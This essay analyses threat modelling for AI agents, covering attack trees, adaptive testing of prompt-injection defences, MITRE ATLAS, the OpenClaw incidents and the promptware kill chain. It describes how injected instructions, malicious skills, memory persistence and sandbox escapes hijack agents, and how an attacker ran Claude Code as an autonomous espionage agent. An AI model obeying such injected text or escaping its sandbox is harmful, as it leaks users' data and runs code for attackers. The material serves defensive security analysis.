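An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal, shown at the top, into the steps and alternatives that achieve it. The attacker must complete all the branches that meet at an "and", but only one of those that meet at an "or". If the analyst can assign a probability to each step, they can use the tree to calculate the probability that the attacker achieves the goal.

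If the steps are independent, the probability that an attacker completes all of them ("and") is the product of their probabilities. Where any one of several alternatives is enough ("or"), the attacker fails only if every alternative fails. For alternatives with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, also written 1 − ∏(1 − p).

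In an invented example, an attacker can try two routes. Route A has two steps, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Route B has one step, with a probability of 0.3. If the attacker tries both and the routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44.

Now suppose the defender improves a control so that the second step of route A succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. Route A's probability of success falls to 0.05, but the total falls only to 1 − (0.95 × 0.7) = 0.335, which is more than three-quarters of its original value. Even closing route A completely would leave 0.3, because route B is still open. The kill chain principle that one block defeats the attack holds for a single route, but an attacker with another route can use that instead.

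This is why analysts look for shared steps. Suppose both routes had to end by sending data out through the same gateway, and a new control there stopped three in four attempts. If the control either works or fails for both routes together, the total falls to 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11, a much larger improvement from a control of similar strength.

These results all assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. Real steps often aren't independent. An attacker skilled enough for the first step is more likely to manage the second, and one careless administrator may have weakened both routes. In the example, if everyone who could complete the second step of route A could also complete the first, that route would succeed with probability 0.4, twice the calculated value. Depending on how the steps are related, the original three numbers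 could give any total from 0.3 to 0.7.

The formula also assumes that the attacker tries every route, and people usually estimate the probabilities from little data. I think they have even less data for a new kind of system, but a rough tree still supports some conclusions.

If an attacker is willing to try both routes and route B stays as it is, no improvement to route A can bring the total below 0.3, whether or not the steps are independent.

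### PASTA

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a well-known formal procedure by Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana that includes all of this. Its seven stages are to define the business objectives, define the technical scope, break the application into its parts, analyse the threats, analyse the weaknesses, model the attacks, and analyse the risk and impact.

The team doesn't consider attackers until the fourth stage. By then it has agreed on what the business needs and drawn a diagram of the system, so it can judge each attack by its effect on something that matters to the business. In the later stages, attack trees help connect weaknesses to threats. The full procedure needs managers, developers and security staff, which is reasonable for a bank but too much for a shop with one IT person.

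### Controls for graded attackers

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND worked through a full example for AI companies. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not misuse through a model's normal interface, so its results don't apply to an attack like the one on the shop's assistant.

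RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, the researchers defined five categories of attacker by resources and capability. The categories range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced nation-state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company run by a co-author of the RAND report. RAND describes the categories as thresholds on a continuum, so a real group may fall between two.

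The researchers then listed the ways someone could reach the weights. They included an attack vector if they found evidence that it had worked in the real world, if several experts testified to real cases that weren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. This produced 38 vectors, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* reports in nine categories, such as running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials.

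Next, the experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker. They revised the scores over several rounds and discussed them in workshops, and RAND published a rounded average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may depend on a few people's judgement.

RAND used this grid to derive five security levels, each with a preliminary benchmark of measures. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, level 1 can withstand amateurs, level 3 can withstand cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a nation-state has made a priority target.

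One of the level 3 measures illustrates the reasoning. Many employees use a model's weights, but few need to read the complete file, so a company can make staff work through interfaces that resist copying. This removes a step that several kinds of thief would rely on. The same measure would do little to protect the model's architecture (its basic structure), because an engineer could memorise it.

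RAND lists only one revision of its report, in June 2024, which added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and added to the appendix on attack vectors. Later work has concentrated on level 5, the highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins turning level 5 into a standard for AI data centres that is meant to be specific, updateable and compatible with productive work. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach that level.

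Nevo, who led the RAND study, also expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable. That would affect the grading, because a criminal group with a strong model might carry out attacks that the experts in 2024 thought only a state could. A company that met level 3 would then still have all the listed controls, but less protection than level 3 is meant to provide.

Outsiders cannot easily check which level the companies have reached, and the following estimates both come from outsiders. The speaker in *Security* estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, while the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at level 3.

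### Can defenders imagine attackers?

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and wrote the book that reprints Aucsmith's characters, has long argued that most people should not start from the attacker. Microsoft had asked its product teams to do their own threat modelling instead of leaving it to a few experts. Microsoft's *The trouble with threat modeling* (2007) reported that some people were great at thinking like an attacker, but others had trouble.

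*Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, compares the advice to think like an attacker with telling people to think like a professional chef. Most people don't know how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour, so the instruction doesn't help them. Engineers know the design of their own software, and the post recommends that they start there.

He later warned in *Modeling Attackers and Their Motives* (2014) that a vivid picture of an attacker can do harm, because defenders who concentrate on one group may miss others or expect that group to repeat what it did last year. Even professionals with enormous budgets misjudge people, and *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* (2016) gives the example of the US government's surprise at the degree of tribal division in Libya. Google's guide to building secure systems similarly describes predicting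 security catastrophes as mostly guesswork, even for experts.

John Kelsey replied in a comment on the 2008 post that, as a security consultant, he had often found serious problems just by sitting with a system's designer and asking questions from an attacker's point of view. The designers usually had all the information they needed, but they liked their systems and had been looking for reasons attacks were impossible. On this account, the exercise requires very little insight into criminals. It makes people ask how something could fail instead of explaining why it works.

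A more general reply is to replace imagination with documented behaviour. An analyst with ATT&CK doesn't have to guess how intruders obtain passwords, and RAND's researchers looked for real cases before they accepted an attack vector. Shostack mostly agrees. He tells defenders to search reports on attackers for usable facts, such as file names and internet addresses, and to skim the speculation about motives. In his book, he allows that attacker profiles may work better for teams that base them on intensive research, though he notes that this could require persuading attackers to be interviewed.

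Shostack's objection is convincing against inventing an attacker's psychology, but weaker against tracing attack routes. The shop's analyst doesn't need to know how a dishonest customer thinks, only that some customers would like a refund they aren't owed and that anyone can write to the assistant. Relying on documented behaviour has its own weakness, because a new kind of system has a short record and attackers change their methods. An analyst can show how strong the evidence is by marking each step of a route as seen in a real attack, demonstrated by researchers, or guessed.

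## Why assume that the attacker knows the defences?

The analyst assumes that the dishonest customer knows the shop's defences, although he probably doesn't. The assumption comes from military cryptography, where people were already arguing about it in the nineteenth century.

### From code books to filters

In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on. The second was that the system, meaning its tables, code books and machines, must not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key, a short piece of information that determines how the cipher scrambles a message, must stay secret, but the third requirement was that correspondents could memorise it and change it at will.

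Kerckhoffs argued that the enemy could get hold of a code book without a traitor's help. If many officers carry the same book, the enemy may capture it in any battle that one of them fights in. For that reason alone he would have dropped the code book that the French army was using. He was less strict about a few people exchanging letters for a short time, and thought many ingenious systems would do for them.

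Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) made the principle a mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every way the system could transform a message and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know the system. First, he answered, if a codebreaker can't tell which of three ciphers produced a message, an analyst can treat the three as one larger system in which part of the key selects the cipher. Second, he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will probably discover the system eventually.

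Many AI defences have nothing like a key. Shannon noted that a cipher with only one possible key gives no secrecy, since anyone who knows the system can reverse it. An email filter that works only while customers don't know its rules has a similar weakness, because the shop has no small secret to change when the rules leak. By contrast, if code restricts the assistant to the sender's own orders, a customer could read every line of it and still not get a stranger's address, as long as he couldn't pass himself off as the stranger.

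### What an attacker may know

Researchers usually describe attackers as having white-box, grey-box or black-box knowledge. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines these levels by access to the model, and also counts attacks that need no access.

| Level | What the attacker has | Who this could be at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No model access | No way to query the model | A supplier whose product descriptions end up in the order records |
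| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | A customer who writes in and reads the replies |
| Grey-box | Some inside knowledge, such as the system prompt or the list of tools | A former developer who remembers the system prompt |
| White-box | The model's internals, including its weights | Anyone who identifies the model, if its weights are public |

NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, further divides black-box attackers into those who see only the model's answers and those who also see how confident the model is in each one. That confidence level can show an attacker whether a failed attempt came close.

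None of these terms specifies whether the attacker knows the defences. A customer might hear from a former employee that the shop filters its email, yet know nothing about the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge of the defences from knowledge of the model. Its attacker knows the system's design, including the defence, and can keep trying, but controls neither the model's weights nor the code that enforces the rules. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows much less. This attacker knows only the published literature on defences in general, and learns from each attempt only whether it succeeded.

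### An average or a maximum

A static test measures a defence against a fixed set of attacks, often ones that somebody wrote before the defence existed. An adaptive test measures the best attack available, within a budget of time, money and attempts, to someone who knows the defence. Let S(a, d) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence d. For a catalogue of n attacks, the two measures are:

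- Static: [S(a₁, d) + S(a₂, d) + … + S(aₙ, d)] ÷ n
- Adaptive: the largest S(a, d) among all the attacks that someone with knowledge K and budget B could produce

The static measure is an average, while the adaptive measure is a maximum. An attacker who has the catalogue can always reuse its best entry, so the adaptive figure for that attacker can't be lower than the static one. Ma and colleagues also call their attacks adaptive, but their attacker's K starts nearly empty and grows with each result.

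Suppose the shop buys an email filter that blocks 95 of 100 catalogued injections. The filter would have a 95% chance of blocking an injection drawn at random from that catalogue. But an attacker who has studied the filter can choose one of the five it missed, and if the filter treats the same text the same way every time, it will not block that email. The shop could update the filter to block all 100, but the attacker can then write a new injection, and the perfect score is only weak evidence that the filter will block it.

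A perfect score can also hide a large difference between defences. A filter that blocked only exact copies of the 100 catalogued emails would stop all of them but let a new one through. Code that restricts the assistant to the sender's own orders would prevent all 100 from revealing a stranger's address, and would still block the query if the email were new.

Nobody can calculate the adaptive figure exactly, because nobody can try every attack. Testers report the result of the best attack they found, so the true figure may be higher. Designers may also be poor judges of their own defences. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers broke thirteen defences that their designers had already tested adaptively.

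### What adaptive tests have found

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get forbidden output from a model). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

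They tested each defence separately, so the result doesn't show how well a combination would work. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works rather than how much computation it takes to break. This seems fair when breaking a defence takes little computation. As they point out, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware isn't secure in the way a good cipher is, since breaking the cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver.

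Later work supports this result for defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small model, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that looked strongest in static tests. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences across five models and found that static tests often greatly overstated the protection. A purpose-built detector stopped every static attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time, even though the attacker didn't know which defence was in place.

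They also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content that the agent reads determine what it does. This is a concern for the shop, whose assistant's job is to work out what to do from customers' emails.

Defences that limit what the agent may do perform better. Ma and colleagues found that some of these still gave protection under adaptive attack. One was Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. In a separate test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

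This was a small test, with one weak model and one template for the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but an attacker could have reused the ordinary attacks and succeeded about 4.2% of the time, so the adaptive attack was probably not the best available. Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with rules outside the model being harder to attack, but doesn't establish it. They also warn that most of the published evidence for this kind of defence still comes from static tests. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) found limited adaptive testing of defences in the studies it selected, but doesn't claim this holds for the whole field.

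The later work therefore does not overturn the 2025 result for filters and similar measures. It also gives some support to David C's advice to put most of the defensive effort into the code around the model.

### How much do real attackers know?

Shahriar and colleagues found that, of the 77 threat papers that state the attacker's access, 51.9% assume black-box access, 27.3% need no access to the model, 15.6% assume white-box access, and 5.2% assume grey-box access. These figures describe what researchers study, so they do not show that about four in five attackers have no inside knowledge. Shahriar and colleagues note that black-box attacks are popular partly because they are convenient to study, requiring no weights or special equipment. The figures also measure access to the model rather than knowledge of its defences, and a researcher with only black-box access may still design an attack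 around a known defence.

The survey supports the narrower conclusion that the shop can't protect its assistant just by hiding how the model works, because many of these attacks don't need inside access.

There is less evidence about real attackers, and some of it suggests that they use simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal information. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had made simple image edits rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. But the study would have missed any attacker who fooled the detector completely, because it sampled only uncertain cases.

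Even with that gap, the study supports the objection that assuming full knowledge overstates the risk from ordinary criminals. To estimate how many addresses it will lose next year, the shop shouldn't assume that every customer has read the filter's code. A filter that fails an adaptive test may still stop most clumsy attempts, and Narisetty and colleagues accept that such defences are useful as one layer among several.

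The assumption is more useful when the shop is deciding whether to rely on the filter alone. One informed customer is enough to expose an address, and he can tell others how he did it. An uninformed customer may also succeed by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate of indirect injection rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred.

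### What secrecy is worth

Relying on a hidden design is known as "security through obscurity", which the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* contrasts sharply with the approach of Kerckhoffs and Shannon. The blog Financial Cryptography (2004), however, argued that plenty of systems do deliver security through obscurity, and that the skill lies in knowing when to break the rules.

Secrecy can delay an attacker. In the example of the 100 injections, an attacker who has the catalogue but knows nothing about the filter would have to try entries at random. Finding one of the five that pass would take about 17 emails on average, while an attacker who knows the filter needs only one. Secrecy therefore helps a lot if the shop suspends a sender after three blocked messages. If someone reads the log a week later, the 16 extra emails may delay the attacker by only an afternoon.

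Kerckhoffs also disagreed with experts who thought that, since wartime orders soon go out of date, a cipher was good enough if the enemy needed three or four hours to break it. He argued that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. He was discussing weak ciphers rather than secret designs, but his second point also applies to the filter, because once a customer has worked out how to get past it, secrecy no longer delays anyone he tells.

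Publishing controls may help attackers, but the shop can assume that attackers know a control without publishing it. It can keep the filter's rules private and test the filter as if they had leaked.

Kerckhoffs favoured openness. He wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach publicly and neighbouring countries could copy. He expected officers who had studied codebreaking to make fewer mistakes that gave away the key. He also published the weaknesses of ciphers then in use, though he acknowledged that France's enemies could exploit such weaknesses.

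His case is strongest when the owner can fix the flaws that readers find. An army can adopt a better cipher, but the shop can't make its language model separate instructions from data. Publishing the filter's exact rules would therefore help attackers more than honest customers. The shop would risk much less by announcing that the assistant can see only the sender's own orders, because knowing about this limit doesn't help anyone get round it.

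Testing the same control at several levels of attacker knowledge would show the shop how much the control depends on secrecy. Testers could attack the filter first as ordinary customers, then with its written description, and finally with its code. Each round would need the same budget and ideally different testers, since people can't forget what they have learned. NIST says that mitigations need testing against strong adaptive attacks, so the shop shouldn't stop after the first round.

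Suppose 2% of attempts succeed when the testers know only what a customer knows, and 60% succeed when they have the code. The filter is then useful against casual fraud, but the shop needs another control before the code leaks. If the figures are 2% and 3%, the shop has much less reason to worry about a leak.

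## What do threat intelligence and kill chains say about attacks on AI agents?

If the shop assumes an informed attacker, it knows how hard to test its controls, but not which attacks to expect. To work that out, security teams use threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed evidence about who attacks, what they want and how they work. Lockheed Martin's defenders relied on it in March 2009, when they recognised an internet address from an earlier attempted attack. Such evidence about attacks on AI agents is only a few years old, and most of it comes from researchers who attacked an agent to test whether the attack would work.

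### MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI

MITRE, which runs the ATT&CK catalogue of intruders' behaviour, keeps a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Like ATT&CK, it arranges techniques under tactics in a chart called the matrix. ATLAS also contains mitigations for particular techniques, and case studies that break real or staged attacks down into the techniques used.

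When MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, it had imported 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK. ATLAS then had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE.

ATLAS has grown since then, and counts now go out of date quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, and that a project with companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, later counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable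 figure for September 2025 is 112 and the list has grown by about half.

MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to develop the techniques for attacks on agents that it added to ATLAS in the September 2025 release. The shop's analyst can use ATLAS to describe the attack in the dishonest customer's email. The injected instruction is *LLM Prompt Injection*, the order lookup is *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, and the reply that sends out the address is *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. An analyst at another company can use the same terms to describe an attack on a different agent, and both can look up the mitigations MITRE lists for each step.

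The same release introduced a grade for the evidence behind a technique, which MITRE calls its maturity:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realised: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

Users can filter the matrix by these grades, so an analyst with little time could start with techniques that attackers have already used. However, a single incident is enough to make a technique "realised", so the grade doesn't distinguish a technique attackers use daily from one they used once in 2024. Each grade also covers a single technique rather than a whole attack route. Attackers might have used every step of the shop's address leak somewhere, without anyone having combined them against an email assistant.

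### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its users' own computers without continuous supervision. People can extend it with "skills", packages that other developers share. MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on it from a ten-day period, and published the results on 9 February, six days after the last of them:

- On 25 January, a researcher reported finding hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed to the internet. Through these it was possible to read credentials for connected services and get the agent to run commands with full privileges inside its container (an isolated environment on the computer).
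- On 26 January, researchers showed that a skill with a hidden instruction could run code on the computer of anyone who installed and used it. Flaws in the registry where people share skills helped them make it look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, a number that those flaws may have inflated.
- On 1 February, a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link was enough to change the agent's settings, escape its sandbox and run commands on the computer itself.
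- On 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an instruction on a web page could make the agent run a script. The script left further instructions for later sessions, and the researchers could then send new ones from a remote server.

MITRE calls these four cases incidents, but researchers carried out all of them. Under MITRE's definitions, the techniques they used should therefore be graded "demonstrated", and most are in its table. It grades supply chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realised", presumably because of other attacks.

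The investigation identified seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". MITRE also says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere, so "unique" can't mean that they work only on OpenClaw. Its table lists fourteen techniques under nine tactics without marking the seven new ones. At least five of the fourteen were already in the September 2025 release, including poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration.

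MITRE combined the cases into an attack graph, a diagram in which one step can belong to several routes. The recurring steps were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such steps "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on.

A control at a chokepoint can weaken several attack routes, but a step that recurs often is not necessarily one that every route must pass through. MITRE's summary of the one-click attack includes no prompt injection, so even a perfect injection filter would have left that route open. All four attacks led to commands or code running on someone else's behalf, which suggests that limiting what the agent can execute, and where, would have come closer to covering every route. Four cases are too few to rank techniques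 by frequency, especially when researchers chose what to attack.

MITRE proposes using a technique's maturity as a proxy for how likely an attack is in the real world. This is better than guessing, but it can mislead, because attackers may have no interest in a technique that researchers demonstrated at a conference and may already be using one that nobody has demonstrated publicly.

The table also gave defenders little guidance on three techniques, listing their mitigations as "Still Under Investigation". These were malicious links, escaping to the host computer, and changing an agent's configuration, which was one of the recurring steps. The one-click attack used all three, but it also depended on a software flaw listed in the public register of vulnerabilities, and developers can usually patch such flaws.

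Other weaknesses in the table come from OpenClaw's design, so patching a few lines of code wouldn't remove them. The same agent reads untrusted content and acts with high privileges. It stores web page text, user commands and skill output in one memory, without recording how far to trust each. It can also delete files or send data out without approval.

### The promptware kill chain

MITRE's graph records particular attacks on one product, while Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose a general sequence of attack stages. They argue that prompt injection has developed from a way to manipulate a chatbot's answers into a way to deliver malicious software, which they call promptware. Promptware is input (text, images or audio) that makes a model misuse the permissions and functions of the application around it.

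Their model adapts the 2011 kill chain and also has seven stages, although they allow that attackers may skip, merge or run several at once. For most stages they review defences that other researchers have proposed. This is a selection:

| Stage | What the attack achieves | Defences proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the model's context, the text it is working from | Screen untrusted text; fix the agent's plan before it reads any; process untrusted text separately from instructions |
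| Privilege escalation | The model does something that it would normally refuse to do (a jailbreak) | Train the model to resist; mark off data from instructions; require several agents to agree |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text gets the model to find out what data and tools it can reach | None specific to this stage |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | Ask a person before saving to memory; filter stored content; reset memory regularly |
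| Command and control | The attacker can send the agent new instructions | None specific to this stage, though screening can help |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | Allow only the tools that the current step needs; isolate sensitive data; detect output that copies the injected text |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or causes some other harm | Check each action against its authorised purpose; sandbox it; supply only the data that the task needs; plant canaries |

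In Brodt and colleagues' model, privilege escalation is a jailbreak that overcomes the agent's training or instructions not to use an ability it already has. This differs from the usual meaning in computer security, where an intruder gains rights that the compromised account didn't have.

The address leak at the shop may not need this stage. Looking up an order and replying to a customer are the assistant's normal work, and Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that initial access alone may be enough when the injected task is something the model would do anyway. The whole attack could then consist of initial access and actions on objective.

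Persistence takes two forms. Injected text may sit in a mailbox or shared document until the agent retrieves it, or it may enter the agent's long-term memory and affect every later session. Command and control requires both persistence and an agent that fetches the attacker's new instructions from outside. The shop could therefore rule out this kind of remote control by having the assistant keep nothing between emails and never search old messages.

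A planning defence can work and still leave the shop exposed. Suppose the developer fixes the assistant's plan as "look up an order, then reply" before the assistant reads the email. An injected instruction can no longer make it issue a refund, because no refund is in the plan. But Brodt and colleagues point out that the injection may still influence the details passed to a planned step. In the shop's case, the injection might change whose order the assistant looks up.

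Brodt and colleagues assess 21 classes of defence and rate only two as outright prevention: separating data from instructions, and sandboxing the agent's actions. They also count rules that block forbidden actions as prevention if the rules are strict enough. The other defences make an attack less likely or limit its damage. Separation and sandboxing take a lot of work to deploy and restrict what the agent can do.

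Neither would fit the shop easily. The assistant has to read a customer's email to work out what the customer wants, so the untrusted text must influence its actions. A sandbox that allowed replies to customers would also allow a reply containing a stranger's address. The ratings are judgements about published designs, not results from new attacks, so they don't predict how a defence would perform against an adaptive attack.

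### Why reconnaissance comes after entry

Intruders in the 2011 kill chain research a target before they send anything, but reconnaissance comes third in the promptware chain because it happens after the injected text is inside the target. An attacker who hides an instruction on a web page may not know which application will read it. Once the instruction is in a model's context, it can cause the model to look for available files, tools it can call and places to store something for later.

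This kind of reconnaissance is optional and still rare. Brodt and colleagues review 36 studies and incidents and mark it in only one, from August 2024. In many of the others, the attacker had designed every step beforehand for a particular application. Somebody must have learned how that application worked, but the seven stages don't include that earlier research.

The order matters to a defender because the two kinds of reconnaissance leave different traces. A dishonest customer might first send the shop several harmless questions to learn what the assistant can look up, and the shop could notice the odd series in its inbox. Reconnaissance from inside the model would appear, if anywhere, in the agent's record of what it read and which tools it called.

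The five stages of NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain, published in 2025, are recon (the attacker's research), poison, hijack, persist and impact, with a loop through which the attacker can extend an attack on an agent. To poison is to put malicious input where the model will read it, and to hijack is to get the model to act on it. Separating these two stages suits the shop well, because it can't stop an injected email from arriving but can prevent the assistant from following it. The promptware chain is more useful for an agent with long-term memory and connections to other agents, because it has separate stages for remote control and spreading, which NVIDIA's model covers only through its loop.

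Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to plan for initial access to succeed. Like David C, they start from the premise that a model can't reliably tell instructions from data. They add that screening is probabilistic and needs constant updating as attacks change. Their advice would fit the shop even without these arguments, because initial access is complete as soon as injected text is in the model's context, and the shop wants its assistant to read every email.

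Defence in depth means that a defender who gives up on blocking the first stage can still stop the attack at a later one. But a particular attack may offer fewer chances to do this than a seven-stage diagram suggests. The address leak has only one stage after entry, so the shop has to stop it at that stage.

### How many attacks pass through four stages?

Brodt and colleagues report in their abstract that at least 21 of the 36 attacks pass through four or more stages, but in their introduction they put the number at 15 or more. Their results support the higher figure. Their summary table lists 13 attacks with four stages and nine with five, and counting the stages attack by attack gives the same total of 22. The introduction may be counting only attacks from 2025 and January 2026, 15 of which had four or more stages. No attack reached six stages.

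The researchers describe a steady increase over time. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. Most of the increase therefore came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on only three attacks. The later change, from 58% to 71%, is small for samples of this size. If two of those 15 attacks had stopped at three stages, the share would have been 62%.

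The count also depends on a broad definition of persistence. EchoLeak, the vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot, has four stages partly because the malicious email stays where the assistant may retrieve it, as many emails do. If only stronger forms of persistence counted, five of the 22 attacks would drop to three stages, leaving 17. This is still nearly half of the collection, so the main claim still holds. Researchers have shown that attacks on real products can involve much more than an injection and an immediate result.

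These were prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, so a defender can't use the proportions to estimate what share of ordinary attacks would go this far. The proportions may partly reflect what researchers found interesting to try, since a demonstration that only leaked data was less worth publishing once somebody had shown that an injection could do so.

The collection is more useful for deciding where to look. Seven of the 21 recent attacks targeted coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to credentials, and six targeted business tools such as Copilot. Data theft was the most common outcome. Only two of the 36 attacks achieved remote control through prompts. Others used an injection to run code and then installed conventional malware. From that point, the defender faces an ordinary intrusion and can use the older kill chain and ATT&CK.

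A longer chain isn't necessarily more harmful than a shorter one. Brodt and colleagues list three-stage attacks that ran code on a machine used by the coding agent Devin, stole users' files from Claude Cowork, and took $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent. The shop shouldn't rank the address leak below another attack just because it has fewer steps.

### Attackers who use AI

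The attacks described so far all target AI systems. People also use AI to attack ordinary targets, which is a different threat with different evidence. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write a convincing email to the shop's bookkeeper, whereas a customer who types an injected instruction by hand is attacking an AI system. One person may do both, for instance by having a model write the injection, but a rise in criminals' use of AI doesn't show that attacks on agents are rising.

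*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest study of this kind, is about attackers' use of AI. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised each account's actions and matched them to the version of ATT&CK then in use. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

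They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three elements: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. They added the elements rather than multiplying them so that one missing element wouldn't reduce the total to zero, as it would for someone who had built working malware but hadn't yet used it.

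The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score. The correlation was 0.27, so technique count explains only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07). The correlation for the attacker's technical skill was similar, at 0.28, once the researchers had removed skill from the score. The median account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier.

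The main example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the attacker behind an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. This attacker compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 differed in how it joined the techniques together. It built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the model carry out and connect many stages of the attack itself.

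Counting the techniques an attacker uses doesn't measure the scale of the attack or show who decides what to do next. A technique counts once whether the attacker tries it on one computer or a thousand. Companies make a similar mistake in defence when they count the ATT&CK techniques they "cover".

The kind of help the attacker wanted was more informative. Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 scored nearly ten points above the average of 46.8.

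These results depend on Anthropic's score, which measures how concerning a case of misuse is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Grading attackers only by the damage they did might give a different correlation. Anthropic could observe only the work that passed through its own models, so an intruder who had Claude write the malware and then moved through the network by hand would appear in the data as someone who only prepared for an attack. The data also include only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail to match with ATT&CK.

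The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more people of low or moderate skill using the models during live operations. If this trend is real, the shop's analyst should be slower to dismiss an attack route just because it needs an expert. The trend fits Nevo's expectation that AI will make less-resourced attackers more capable, although the study doesn't measure how many of their attacks succeeded.

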